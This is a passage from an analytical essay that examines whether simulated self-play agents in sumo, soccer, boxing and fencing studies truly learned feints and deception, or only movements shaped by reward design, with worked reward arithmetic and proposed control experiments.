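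The behaviour is a lure only if the agent draws the charge as well as dodging it. According to the paper, the opponent had already learned to charge, so it might have charged wherever the other agent stood. Retreating to the edge more often against chargers than against other opponents would be evidence of luring, but Bansal and colleagues don't report this comparison. The paper doesn't count sidesteps or include a control condition for them, and its appendix on additional results contains only the wind test.

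### The kicker's left-right movement

Once close to the ball, the kicker moved quickly left and right, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the goalkeeper. They also write that the goalkeeper learned to move in response to the kicker's motion. A feint could therefore have worked, but they do not report how often the goalkeeper followed the side-to-side movement or where the shot went afterwards.

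The simplest alternative explanation is that the kicker was lining up its shot. The ball's position varied during training, and the kicker learned to walk to it. The kicker then had to place a foot at the right spot behind the ball without nudging it away, and small sideways steps are a natural way to do this.

Balance is another possible explanation. The kicker arrives at speed, has no ankle motors, and is about to stand on one leg, so it may need a few quick steps to steady itself.

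The rewards might also have encouraged some dawdling. During the exploration phase, a kicker received 5 points for every step it stayed upright, and lost fewer points the closer it was to the ball. It could therefore gain points overall by staying beside the ball, depending on how far the ball was from the goal.

Even the competition reward can favour delay, because of the discount factor. Suppose a kicker has a 40 per cent chance of scoring, so its average reward for the shot is 0.4 × 1000 − 0.6 × 1000 = −200. If it sways for 40 steps first and its chances stay the same, discounting changes that average to about −164. The average reward rises by about 36 points because the sway postpones a probable loss, even if it doesn't deceive the opponent.

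For a kicker that scores 60 per cent of the time, the average is +200, and the same delay lowers it by 36 points. A 40-step sway would have to raise the scoring rate to about 62.2 per cent to make up for the delay. A persistent sway would therefore be better evidence of some benefit in a successful kicker than in one that usually fails, though the benefit could still be a steadier kick.

As with the sidestep, the reward had no term for the sway, and the paper gives neither a count nor a control. "Fool" is its authors' interpretation of what they saw. They knew the system well and may be right, but readers can't check this from anything published with the paper.

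### From "fooling" to "deke"

The paper's abstract lists "fooling opponents" among the learned skills, along with running and kicking. OpenAI's post uses the word "faking" instead and describes it as one of the physical skills that self-play lets agents discover. Tom's Hardware's *AI Agents Can Learn New Physical Skills On Their Own* repeated the list, including faking, and added that the agents had learned these skills "all on their own".

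Quartz gave a more detailed account, in which one agent lured its opponent to the edge and deceived it into lunging forward, so the agent that dodged the charge had also provoked it. Quartz also quotes Igor Mordatch, who led the research, as saying that the agents learned "strategies like deception". The extra details may have come from Mordatch or from the videos.

But according to the same Quartz article, the team did not know whether the agent had predicted that the sidestep would help it win, or had sidestepped by accident and been rewarded until the move became a habit. The paper does not include this caveat. If the agent predicted the charger's reaction, that would point to represented intention. If an accidental step was rewarded because the charger made a mistake, that would point to functional deception. Quartz does not mention a third possibility, that the agent learned the step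 for some other reason and the charger's exit was a side effect.

In *First AI Learned to Walk, Now It's Wrestling, Playing Soccer*, a piece for Discover magazine, Engelking called the sidestep a "last-second deke". A deke is a fake in ice hockey, and "last-second" adds a claim about timing that the paper doesn't make. Engelking then reminds readers that "it's all math", which is true but doesn't help show whether the fake was intentional, since a network that forecasts its opponent's reaction is also doing maths.

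In a January 2018 blog summary of the paper, Adrian Colyer similarly describes the kicker's sway as "dummy movements", a football term for a pretended kick or pass, and remarks that the agents' strategies feel quite human. All of these descriptions rely on the same recordings from the same research team, so their agreement doesn't make it more likely that the movements are deceptive.

### When the body changes as well

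In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks that fought over a cube, with their bodies and controllers evolving together. His page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* has film of the results and outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

The creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds. If d₁ and d₂ were the final distances of the two creatures from the cube, the first one scored

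f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

with an adjustment for surrounding the cube. A creature 1 unit away scored 1.0 if its opponent was also 1 unit away, but 1.5 if the opponent was 3 units away. Keeping the opponent off was therefore part of what Sims asked for, though the formula didn't specify how. Populations typically had 300 members. The best fifth survived each generation, and their altered copies and crosses filled the other places.

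In Sims's simulated contests for control of a cube, one creature nudged the cube aside and then pinned down its smaller opponent. Others covered the cube to block access. The overall winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. To prevent creatures from simply growing tall and falling onto the cube, Sims made each one start behind a sloping plane that pushed taller bodies further back.

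When Sims played the best creatures against new opponents, most behaved much the same way whatever the opponent did. One crab-like creature walked straight past the cube and over its rival. A few did adapt, such as an arm that used light sensors to follow the cube when it moved. Someone watching a film of one match could easily mistake a fixed routine for a response to the other creature, and would need to see other matches to tell which it was.

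Three decades later, *CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combined changing bodies with the kind of self-play used by Bansal and colleagues. Its agents are ants with four legs, bugs with six and spiders with eight. Five numbers describe the proportions of each leg, and thicker limbs get stronger joints. At the start of every match, one part of the policy sets these numbers and another controls the resulting body. The games are Run to Goal and a sumo arena from *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017), a companion study to Bansal and colleagues' 2017 paper.

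Huang and colleagues describe a bug that grew three very strong legs, clamped them onto one of its opponent's legs and turned the opponent over. In Run to Goal, agents grew heavy front legs and used their momentum to throw themselves forward. Some spiders grew two or three long legs that formed a triangular support with the shorter ones. Others had long side legs and short front and back legs, and spread their legs to resist impacts.

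The wide spider stance fits the tipping formula, since longer side legs increase b. But much of the stance comes from the spider's body, so it is present before the opponent does anything. Huang and colleagues also explain the triangular support as a remedy for the spider's trouble coordinating eight legs, much as the humanoid's crouch is explained by its missing ankle motors.

Their rewards influenced these tactics too. In Sumo, agents could earn step-by-step rewards for staying near the centre, moving towards the opponent and quickly pushing it out. These rewards faded out halfway through training in Sumo and lasted until the end in Run to Goal, so they covered a larger share of training than in the 2017 study. Each player lost 1000 points for a draw in Sumo, and a defeated player lost 2000, so, unlike in the 2017 game, a spider that held its ground for a draw scored better than one that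 lost.

Huang and colleagues also removed a tactic they didn't want. Without preliminary training, spiders in Run to Goal could learn to jump over their opponents and avoid the fight, so the researchers first trained the agents to move forward close to the ground. Published lists of emergent tactics can omit behaviour that the designers trained away before the final runs.

In matches between members of the same species, agents with evolved bodies won more often than those with the original bodies in all six comparisons. Each win rate comes from 100 rounds, so its standard error is up to 5 percentage points. The rates compare body and policy together, so they don't measure how much the clamping or the wide stance contributed. One clear failure came in Run to Goal, where the small original ant got underneath the evolved bug, lifted it off the ground and carried it to the goal.

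### What recordings can settle

A recording can show that a movement occurred and was physically possible for that body. With a large, unselected set of recordings, someone can also count how often an agent sidesteps with and without an opponent charging at it, or how often the goalkeeper starts moving before the kicker changes direction. A highlights reel can't support such counts because its editors chose striking clips.

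Telling a scoring rate of 62.2 per cent from one of 60 per cent, the break-even case for the successful kicker, would take about 7,500 shots of each kind, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A simulator can run that many shots, but nobody could see such a difference by watching a few dozen penalties.

Even records of 15,000 shots could mislead researchers about whether swaying helps. A kicker might sway mainly when the goalkeeper is well placed, so that swayed shots score less often even though each sway helps. Or it might sway mainly when it has time to spare, so that swayed shots score more often because they are easier. To find out what the sway does, researchers have to remove it while keeping the rest of the situation the same, for example by starting many matches from one saved position and suppressing the sideways movement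 in half of them.

*Emergent tool use from multiagent autocurricula*, a later study of simulated hide-and-seek, describes as many as six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. It warns that judging progress by watching agents' behaviour will become intractable in larger and more open-ended environments.

More footage alone can't show whether a network represents an intention to deceive or only behaves in a way that misleads its opponent, because a network that predicts a charging opponent's path and one that doesn't could produce identical matches.

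## Training experiments on what produces the tactics

Recordings of matches don't show whether a tactic came from the early reward for basic skills, from the competition, or from the particular opponents an agent faced. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one part of training and comparing the resulting agents. Bansal and colleagues ran several such comparisons in 2017, and recent work on humanoid boxing adds recordings of human athletes, which their agents did not have. Most of these experiments measure who wins, so readers have to infer how much any one tactic contributed.

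### When the exploration reward never fades

Bansal and colleagues' agents normally lose their exploration reward early in training. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept it at full strength throughout, on top of the competition reward:

r_t = s_t + I[t = T] R

They then matched the two groups against each other in Sumo and in Kick and Defend, playing 800 games at each of several points in training. The agents whose exploration reward had faded won by a clear margin in both contests, and in Kick and Defend they did so as both kickers and goalkeepers.

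In Sumo, the losing agents just stood and moved towards the centre. The losing goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend. The losing kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a goalkeeper from the other group easily stopped them.

Standing still scored well because of how the reward was calculated. Suppose a sumo humanoid has 500 steps left and earns an exploration reward of 3.7 points per step near the centre, as in the invented example in the first section. After discounting, those steps are worth about 680 points, and the 1000-point penalty for a draw shrinks to about 82 because it is 500 steps away. Standing still is therefore worth about 598. An attack that ends the match at once and succeeds with probability p is worth 2000p − 1000, so it beats standing still only if p is above 0.80. Without the exploration reward, standing still is worth −82,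 and attacking is better if p is above 0.46. In self-play the opponent is usually about as strong as the agent, so few attacks are 80 per cent likely to succeed.

The kicker's habit has a similar origin. Its exploration reward falls as it gets farther from the ball and as the ball gets farther from the goal. Kicking the ball five units forward gains about five points per step because the ball is closer to the goal, but loses about five because the kicker is farther from the ball. Carrying the ball the same distance gains the five points without the loss.

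This is fairly good evidence that the fighting in the sumo ring came from the competition reward, since agents with the same body that could rely on the exploration reward didn't learn to fight. It is weaker evidence about the fighting stance, because those agents stood too. They are close to the control group needed to test where the stance came from, but Bansal and colleagues don't report either group's posture.

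The comparison also changes two things at once. Agents in the fading group had little competition reward early in training and no exploration reward later, whereas the others had both rewards throughout. The losers' habits suggest that the lasting exploration reward made them worse, but a third group, with full competition reward from the start and a fading exploration reward, would have shown whether it did.

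### Which opponents an agent meets in training

Another experiment varied how far back in training the opponents came from. The software drew each opponent at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. With δ = 1 an agent always met the latest version, and with δ = 0 it could meet any version since the start. Bansal and colleagues trained a sumo agent for each of four values of δ and played the four against each other, once with humanoids and once with ants.

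| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid loses | Ant wins | Ant loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Newest fifth of history (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Newer half (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| All of history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The remaining matches were draws. Each figure is an average over 30 snapshots, taken every 100 training cycles after the first 3000, and each win rate is based on 800 matches.

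Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, as one would expect if each side keeps adapting to the other's newest habit. Ants did best when their opponents came from the whole training history, but humanoids trained this way lost slightly more often than those trained against only the latest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps.

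The schedule makes this plausible. The exploration reward fades over the first 500 cycles. At cycle 1000, an agent that draws opponents from all of history meets one from those first 500 cycles in half its matches, while an agent that draws from the newer half of history never does. At cycle 3000, the first agent still meets these early opponents in a sixth of its matches.

The experiment seems to have used one training run per setting. Playing 800 matches gives a precise estimate of one agent's win rate, but it doesn't show how much that rate would vary between runs with the same δ, so some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.35 could be luck.

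The choice of opponents should affect tactics as well as strength. If every opponent charges, a sumo agent can win by sidestepping whenever anything approaches. That habit won't work against every opponent if some push more slowly, so training against both kinds might teach the agent to sidestep depending on how its opponent moves. Counting sidesteps against fast and slow opponents for each value of δ in the same data could test this, but the paper reports only wins and losses.

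In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) train several pairs of agents together. They play every pairing, then train each agent against the rival that currently does best against it, instead of a random past opponent. They report that this works better in several games, including simulated sumo. A feint that never varies should fare poorly under this rule, because the rival that has learned to ignore it becomes the next training partner. Their proof that the method converges assumes convex-concave payoffs, which they acknowledge may not hold for neural networks.

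Zhong and colleagues also point out that fictitious play guarantees convergence only on average, so even with an ideal version of it, a kicker shown on video could sway in a way that a good defender would exploit.

The usual measure of that weakness is exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to its best response. In the kicker's game from the section on game theory, if the kicker always feints and the defender always follows, the defender could gain 0.6 by moving the other way. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) note in *DiffFP* that Bansal and colleagues tested ways of sampling opponents but did not measure exploitability. Matches among four agents cannot replace that measurement, because none of the four trained to beat the other three.

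Karthikeyan and Pant attribute part of the problem to policies whose action distribution has a single peak, which tend to fit the most recent opponents and neglect earlier ones. Their policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so it can keep distinct options, such as going left or right. They report faster convergence and more robust play in racing and particle games, neither of which involves bodies that can lose their balance.

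### Overfitting to one opponent or one ball

Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for very long became good against particular kinds of opponent but did badly against others, such as those from runs with a different random seed. Win rates also oscillated during training as each side adjusted to the other. The researchers therefore trained three sumo policies as a pool, matching each policy against randomly chosen members of the pool, including past versions. For comparison, they trained three separate policies by ordinary self-play. They then took the policy with the highest reward over the last 500 cycles from each trio and played the two against each other for 800 games at a time.

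The humanoid trained in the pool did significantly better, while the two methods performed about equally for ants. Comparing the best of three policies from each method was a sensible precaution, because otherwise the pool could have won merely by having three chances to find a good policy. Bansal and colleagues suspect that ants behave much the same from run to run, so a pool adds little variety.

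A tactic that appears in a single run, such as the humanoid sidestep, may exploit a quirk of one opponent's charge and fail against opponents from other runs. If the sidestep also appeared in a pool, where opponents have different training histories, it would more likely be a general defence against charging. The paper reports only that humanoids from the pool behaved more robustly.

Kickers trained with the ball always in the same place learned to kick it only from there, and kickers that faced a lot of variation from the start didn't learn to kick at all. Gradually increasing the variation solved the problem. The fixed-ball kickers could help explain why kickers sway in front of the goalkeeper. If the sway just lines up the foot, kickers trained with a fixed ball should need much less of it, whereas if it serves to mislead the goalkeeper, they should still sway. Bansal and colleagues trained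 both kinds of kicker but don't compare their steps.

### Boxing with recorded human movement

The 2017 agents had no human movement to copy. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human movement data to train a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 driven joints, to box. The August 2026 version of the paper compares agents with and without several parts of the training, including the human data. The February version (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the data and rewards.

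Professional boxers wearing motion-capture equipment recorded 46 clips, about 14 minutes in total. Mirroring the clips left to right doubled this to roughly 30 minutes of strikes, defensive moves, footwork and transitions. The researchers then fitted the movements to the robot's proportions and trained the robot in three stages.

The first stage is imitation. A policy receives the next few poses of a clip and earns reward for matching them without falling over.

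In the second stage, an encoder network learns to compress each piece of movement into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder network learns to turn that code and the robot's current state back into joint commands. The boxing policy then chooses codes, which the decoder turns into joint commands. Even a code chosen at random should therefore produce something like a piece of boxing, whereas random joint commands would make the robot fall.

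The third stage begins with a warm-up against a stationary opponent. The policy earns reward for facing and approaching this opponent and for landing punches. It also earns a style reward from a motion prior, a separate network that learns to distinguish recorded movement from simulated movement. The style reward is higher when this network classifies the policy's movements as recorded. Two agents fight each other only after this warm-up.

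They fight under a form of fictitious self-play, in which each side learns to beat the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Each agent has two networks. One learns by PPO, the algorithm used in 2017, to beat the current opponent. The other learns to imitate a random sample of up to a million of the first network's past choices, and so stands for the agent's average behaviour. During training an agent switches between the two. (Which one it uses more is unclear, because the formula gives the average network 10 per cent of the choices and the pseudocode gives it 90 per cent.)

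This average can misrepresent feints because the second network learns by minimising the squared distance between its output and the stored codes. If an agent has dodged left and right equally often in the same situation, the output with the smallest error lies between the two. That output may be neither dodge, just as averaging left and right in the kicker's game would give a shot straight down the middle. Game theory calls instead for a random choice between left and right.

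The full system was still the strongest of the nine agents that Yin and colleagues compared. The table shows its win rate against each of the others. The other two columns, landing rate and engagement, come from bouts against the agent that trained only against the latest opponent. Landing rate is the share of attempted punches that made contact with enough force, and engagement is the share of time an agent spent within striking range and facing its opponent.

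| Agent | Full system's win rate against it | Landing rate | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | – | 0.685 | 0.824 |
| Random past opponents (fictitious self-play) | 68.52% | 0.420 | 0.650 |
| Latest opponent only (naive self-play) | 76.24% | 0.350 | 0.580 |
| No motion prior | 82.41% | 0.490 | 0.720 |
| One fixed opponent | 84.47% | 0.231 | 0.495 |
| Joint-level control with motion prior | 92.50% | 0.285 | 0.465 |
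| Warm-up only | 95.38% | 0.210 | 0.450 |
| No warm-up | 98.50% | 0.050 | 0.120 |
| Joint-level control without motion prior | 100.0% | 0.142 | 0.315 |

Self-play improved punching accuracy much more than training against a fixed opponent did. After the warm-up alone, agents landed 21 per cent of their punches on a moving opponent. Training against one fixed opponent raised this to only 23 per cent, while the three complete forms of self-play raised it to 35, 42 and 68.5 per cent. Training against randomly chosen past opponents, which is close to what Bansal and colleagues did, again worked better than training against only the latest one.

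Agents that skipped the warm-up landed only 5 per cent of their punches. Beginners score too rarely to learn from their successes, which is much the same reason the 2017 agents needed an exploration reward.

The sumo humanoids learned to fight through joint torques alone, after a training phase that rewarded standing. They are a counterexample, at least in simulation and with a simpler body of 17 joints, to Yin and colleagues' claim that joint-level self-play inevitably leads to physical collapse before any usable tactics can emerge. The failure in the boxing experiment is a result about that robot and that training scheme.

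### What a win in the boxing ring measures

A test bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground, and that robot loses, so an agent can win without boxing well. The agent without warm-up landed only 5 per cent of its punches, while the joint-level agent without a motion prior landed 14.2 per cent. The agent without warm-up still won 94.17 per cent of their bouts, presumably by staying on its feet.

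The landing rate comes closer to measuring skill, but it counts any punch with a contact force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram. It also doesn't distinguish a punch that follows a feint from one that meets no defence.

Both versions of the paper report the same win rates, but the February version describes them as averages over 20 bouts and the August version as averages over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts. Twenty bouts scored only as wins or losses can't produce a rate of 68.52 per cent, so the later description fits better. With some 82,000 bouts, the sampling error would be only about 0.2 percentage points, but as with the sumo experiments, that figure excludes variation between training runs.

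An agent scores for engagement only while it is between 0.5 and 1.2 metres from its opponent and faces it to within about 26 degrees. Yin and colleagues say that this penalises tactical avoidance. A boxer who drifts out of range to draw a lunge, or turns away to invite a punch, would lose points even if the trick worked. The engagement score therefore can't show whether an agent has learned to lure its opponent.

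The training rewards lean the same way. The February version lists their weights for the competitive stage:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Facing the opponent squarely | +1.2 per step |
| Moving towards it at 1 m/s or more | +0.5 per step |
| Moving a fist quickly towards its torso | up to +1.5 per step |
| Landing a hit | +50 |
| Taking a hit | −8 |
| Opponent falls / agent falls | +0.3 / −0.3 |

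A small term also covers the difference in force between blows given and taken. Together, the listed terms make up 80 per cent of the total reward, and style makes up the rest.

The policy acts 50 times a second, so facing the opponent earns 60 points per second, while knocking it down earns 0.3 points. If training bouts end at a fall, as test bouts do, a knockdown also stops the agent from earning more points for facing its opponent. In 2017, sumo agents that could earn steady points by standing in the centre didn't learn to fight. The boxing agents did, no doubt because they earned their steady points by facing, approaching and punching. The designers' rewards specified how to box in much more detail than Bansal and colleagues' rewards specified how to do sumo, where for most of training agents were rewarded only for the result.

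Under these rewards, an agent that backs away for two seconds scores 50 points less than one that advances at full speed for the same time. Landing a hit earns 50 points, so a two-second lure would have to produce an extra hit just to match steady advancing.

When two boxers hit each other equally hard, each gains 50 in reward and loses 8, so trading punches benefits both. Yin and colleagues analyse the contest as a zero-sum game and argue that, under further assumptions, their training approaches an equilibrium of that game. The rewards in the February version aren't zero-sum, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

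### The guard, and who put it there

Yin and colleagues trained one agent without the motion prior but kept the decoder, which had learned from the boxers' movements. This agent still approached aggressively, but its strikes were erratic and it adopted unnatural postures instead of the standard guard. It landed 49 per cent of its punches, compared with 68.5 per cent for the full system.

So even when agents could use movements from human boxing, they didn't keep the boxers' guard after competitive training. The reward weights may be one reason. Landing a punch earns 50 points and blocking one saves 8, so an agent's fists are worth more for punching than for guarding its head. The landing rates suggest that style may also improve the boxing, but they measure attack and don't show whether the guard stopped any punches.

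The designers therefore intended the guard in the full system, because they chose the training data and rewarded the agents for resembling it. In contrast, Bansal and colleagues' 2017 sumo humanoids had no human example, so their crouch was not an imitation of a wrestler. The rise in landing rates shows that competition did select among movements in the boxing system, but human-looking movements are not evidence that the agents discovered anything.

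Yin and colleagues judged human-likeness from simulation snapshots, looking for slips, counters and rhythmic footwork. A slip is a small movement of the head or trunk out of the path of a punch, so identifying one depends on timing. A still image of a leaning robot could show a slip, a recovery from a stumble, or part of a clip that would have played even without an incoming punch. The February version of the paper concludes that "slip-and-counter tactics" emerged, but the August version's conclusion omits this claim. Neither version counts slips or compares an agent's behaviour with and without an incoming punch.

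Yin and colleagues also ran the policies on two real G1 robots in a motion-capture room. Cameras tracked markers on each robot's pelvis, and the system combined these with the robots' own joint readings to locate the fists and torsos. The robots stayed stable while boxing and making contact. The researchers give no win rate, landing rate or engagement score for these bouts, so it is unclear whether any of the tactics work on real hardware as the movements do.

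### Telling a learned feint from a copied one

Feints are particularly hard to interpret when agents learn from human recordings. Professional boxers feint all the time, so a clip may contain a complete feint, such as a half-thrown left, a pause and then a right. An agent that reproduces the clip copies the boxer's feint. Competition might still have selected the feint because opponents fall for it, in which case it works as deception even though the movement is borrowed. Or the style reward might have preserved it although no opponent ever reacts.

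A more interesting case is a feint that combines familiar pieces in a new way, such as the start of a punch from one clip followed by a step from another. The February version maps the codes that the decoder uses and finds moving and striking in separate clusters, with combined movements lying between the two and overlapping both. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can pass smoothly between moving and striking. If they are right, agents have the parts for such a feint, but the map doesn't show whether an agent ever put them together in a bout.

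Copying the recordings more closely did not make the robot box better. With 64 numbers per code instead of 32, its average tracking error fell from 38.5 mm to 35.0 mm, but it won only 39.2 per cent of its bouts against the 32-number version. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger space of choices, which slows the search for tactics.

A feint can also work only if the opponent can observe it. In the February version, a boxing policy receives the positions of its own fists relative to the opponent's torso, and of the opponent's fists relative to its own. It receives no information about the opponent's head, hips or feet. A punch that stops halfway could fool these agents, but a dip of the shoulder or a stamp of the front foot, which can mislead a human, would have no effect unless it also moved a fist or the torso. If an agent does feint with its shoulder in a video, the movement is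 almost certainly copied from human boxing.

*Control Strategies for Physically Simulated Characters Performing Two-player Competitive Sports* (Won, Gopinath and Hodgins, 2021), an earlier study of simulated boxing and fencing, uses the same general order. The characters learn basic skills first and then strategies for whole bouts, which the researchers compare to the way people learn a sport. The abstract describes the results as tactical and natural-looking but doesn't mention feints, so it offers no clear example of a learned one. *Character Animation in Two-Player Adversarial Games* does report feints, but it calculates its characters' strategies with game theory.

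In a two-stage design like the one Won and colleagues used, where agents learn basic skills before they compete, comparing play before and after the second stage would help show which tactics come from competition. A feint already present after the first stage belongs to the basic skills, but one that appears only after the bouts begin is more likely to be a product of competition, especially if it becomes more frequent when opponents react to it and rarer when they don't.

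Researchers could also test the source of the feints more directly in systems that learn from human recordings, by removing every clip that contains a feint and retraining the whole system. They would then search the new bouts for punches that stop short, draw the opponent's guard and are followed by a different punch. Any they found would have to come from training, because the remaining clips would contain no feints to copy.

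## Feints and misdirection put in by design

Some simulated fighters feint because a programmer gave them the means to, and some agents mislead an observer because they are rewarded for it. The designers of these systems clearly intended deception, so the systems are a useful standard for judging the sidesteps and sways of 2017.

### Sword fights solved as games

In *Character Animation in Two-Player Adversarial Games* (2010), by Wampler, Andersen and colleagues, a program calculates how the animated fighters should move, rather than having them learn by playing each other. Their movements come from motion-capture clips linked in a motion graph, which specifies where one clip can lead into another. At each decision, each fighter chooses a path through this graph that lasts a fixed time, called the lookahead, which is usually a quarter to a third of a second. Both fighters choose at once,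 and neither can respond to the other's choice until the lookahead is over.

For every pair of choices, the program calculates

immediate reward + γV(next state)

where V estimates the future reward if both fighters play optimally from then on. These sums form a table like the one in the kicker's game. The program finds the table's equilibrium and picks each fighter's path at random with the equilibrium probabilities. Calculating V for the sword game took about six hours on a cluster of 30 machines, but each decision during a fight takes only about a hundredth of a second.

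Wampler and colleagues gave each sword fighter five attacks, each with a matching block. Some attacks begin along one line and can then either continue or switch to another. No clip in the graph is itself a feint. The designers built in the option to switch but did not reward it, and the equilibrium calculation determined when a fighter should use it.

Suppose a sword lands 0.3 seconds after the attacker's last chance to switch lines, and a block takes 0.2 seconds. With a lookahead of 0.25 seconds, a defender that picks the wrong block at that last chance can't choose again until 0.05 seconds before the sword lands, which is too late. With a lookahead of 0.1 seconds, it can choose again with 0.2 seconds left and still stop the blow.

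Wampler and colleagues varied the lookahead in a game of tag where one character tries to tackle another. At 0.25 seconds, characters near each other chose partly at random, and the runner led the tackler one way and then quickly changed direction. At 0.1 seconds, such tricks were of little use and the behaviour was entirely deterministic. Because only the reaction time changed, this is unusually direct evidence about why misdirection works. The 2017 kicker could be tested similarly by retraining it against a goalkeeper quick enough to wait for the shot. Its sway should then disappear if it works by misleading the goalkeeper, but remain if it lines up the foot.

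Near the tackler, the runner often took a series of very quick steps, similar to the kicker's. Wampler and colleagues explain that these steps make the runner less predictable and help it dodge quickly to either side. But the steps could help even if the tackler ignored them, because a runner that hasn't shifted its weight to one side can still go either way. This is another possible explanation for the kicker's sway that doesn't involve deception.

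The program comes close to represented intention because it considers the opponent's possible replies before selecting a move. In its basic form, it guards against all of them rather than predicting one. An optional addition lets the designer specify an opponent's habit, such as always turning left, and the program then selects the move that works best against it.

Although these feints are well understood, Wampler and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not report how often a defender blocked the line that the attacker had just abandoned.

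### Feints assembled from real punches

Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, give a more explicit recipe. They split an attack into a stretch-out phase, in which the fist travels towards the opponent, a contact phase, which earns the points, and a retraction phase. The retraction roughly reverses the stretch-out, because a boxer usually starts and ends a punch in a similar posture. A feint can therefore skip the contact and still be a smooth movement. Their generator makes feints in three ways:

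- It finds a similar pose in the stretch-out and the retraction, and joins the movement before the first to the movement after the second.
- It cuts the stretch-out short and plays it backwards.
- It takes the last part of the retraction and combines it with its own reversal.

A feint made this way earns no points, so Liu and Peng always follow it with an attack. The program chooses the attack first, then searches backwards for a feint that ends close to the attack's starting pose. A boxer who ends a feint with the left foot forward can't go straight into a punch that starts with the right foot forward. In their main example, a fake punch to the head draws the opponent's guard, and a hook to the waist follows.

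The length of the feint matters too. If it is too short, the real punch arrives while the opponent is still defending, and if it is too long, the opponent hits first. Suppose the opponent's block ends 0.5 seconds after the feint begins and its counterpunch would land at 0.9 seconds. A follow-up that takes 0.3 seconds to land then needs a feint of between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. (This rule treats a block as protection against everything, which doesn't suit the main example. A guard in front of the head leaves the waist open, so the hook might do better to land before the guard comes down.)

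During a bout, the feinting boxer has a second policy network and a module that simulates upcoming moves. The module starts when the boxer is close to a pose from which it could launch a high-scoring attack but its regular policy gives that attack a low probability, most likely because the opponent would counter it. The module combines feints with attacks, scores each combination, and compares the results with what the regular policy would score over the same number of steps. If a combination scores higher, the boxer carries it out without using the regular policy.

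Leaving out the sums over players and states, the score at the start of training is

0.5(0.67S + 0.33L) + 0.5D

where S is the reward during the feint and the follow-up, L is the average reward afterwards, and D measures how much the feint changes the pattern of positions and actions in the match. Within S, the follow-up has a large weight and the feint itself a small one. The designers thus supplied the feints and also a scoring rule that favours them. D might look like a measure of whether the opponent reacts, but the feinting boxer's own new movements would raise it even if the opponent ignored them.

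### The boxing tests and their controls

Liu and Peng tested the method in a simplified boxing game. The boxers move on a flat plane, and a list of numbers represents their limbs and trunk. Their 22 behaviours come from Mixamo, an animation library. Liu and Peng trained the boxers with each of four multi-agent learning algorithms (MADDPG, MASAC, MATD3 and MAD3PG), for 75,000 game iterations in one-on-one matches and 150,000 in three-on-three matches. Only one boxer in each match could use the feint system, and every boxer received its own reward, even within a team.

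In the one-a-side matches without feints, the two boxers ended up with similar rewards under three of the four algorithms. Under the fourth, MASAC, the boxer that was later given feints was already ahead at times. With feints, that boxer had a clear advantage under all four algorithms, but its lead under MASAC is weaker evidence that the feints helped. In the three-a-side matches, the feinting boxer earned more than its opponents and also more than its own teammates.

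Liu and Peng show these gains only as curves, without error bars, and they have not released their code. In a separate test based on AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, they report exploitability of about 0.049 for agents with feints and 0.097 for agents without. However, they calculated exploitability with their own score, which favours feints, so the lower figure doesn't directly show that the agents were harder to beat. They also interpret the lower figure as a sign of greater diversity, but a policy can be hard to exploit without being varied, for instance in a game where one action is always best.

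The bigger problem is that the feinting boxer also had an extra network and the ability to look ahead, which its opponents lacked. A boxer with the same advantages that combined only ordinary punches might have gained just as much. A fairer experiment would give both sides the extra network and look-ahead, and replace one side's feints with pauses of equal length. If the pauses worked as well, the benefit would come from the timing of the follow-up and not from the feint's resemblance to a punch.

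### Could ordinary learning have found a feint?

Liu and Peng claim that existing learning methods can't model feints effectively, because feints require active, intricate planning. Their experiments don't show this. It's unclear from the paper whether a boxer without the feint system could break off a punch halfway. If it had to finish every punch it started, it couldn't feint, however well it learned.

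If a boxer without the feint system could break off a punch, the similar rewards in matches without that system don't show that neither boxer feinted, since two boxers that had both learned to feint would also earn similar rewards. Liu and Peng would have to search those bouts for abandoned punches to find out, but they report only rewards.

Learning a feint this way would probably be slow. An abandoned punch takes time and earns no reward, so a beginner has to try both the feint and the right follow-up by chance before it benefits. If that took five choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.2, it would happen on average once in 3,125 attempts. Discounting, which Liu and Peng also point to, is hardly a serious obstacle to a two-second feint, because with the discount factor from the 2017 study, a reward forty steps away keeps 82 per cent of its value.

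Planning isn't necessary in principle either. The kicker in the simple game learns to feint because its accidental shots to the other side score more often. Liu and Peng themselves describe the boxing system of Won and colleagues as learning feint-like behaviour from motion clips. Liu and Peng's results support only the narrower claim that one boxer with ready-made feints and the ability to look ahead did better than boxers with neither.

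### Hiding a target among landmarks

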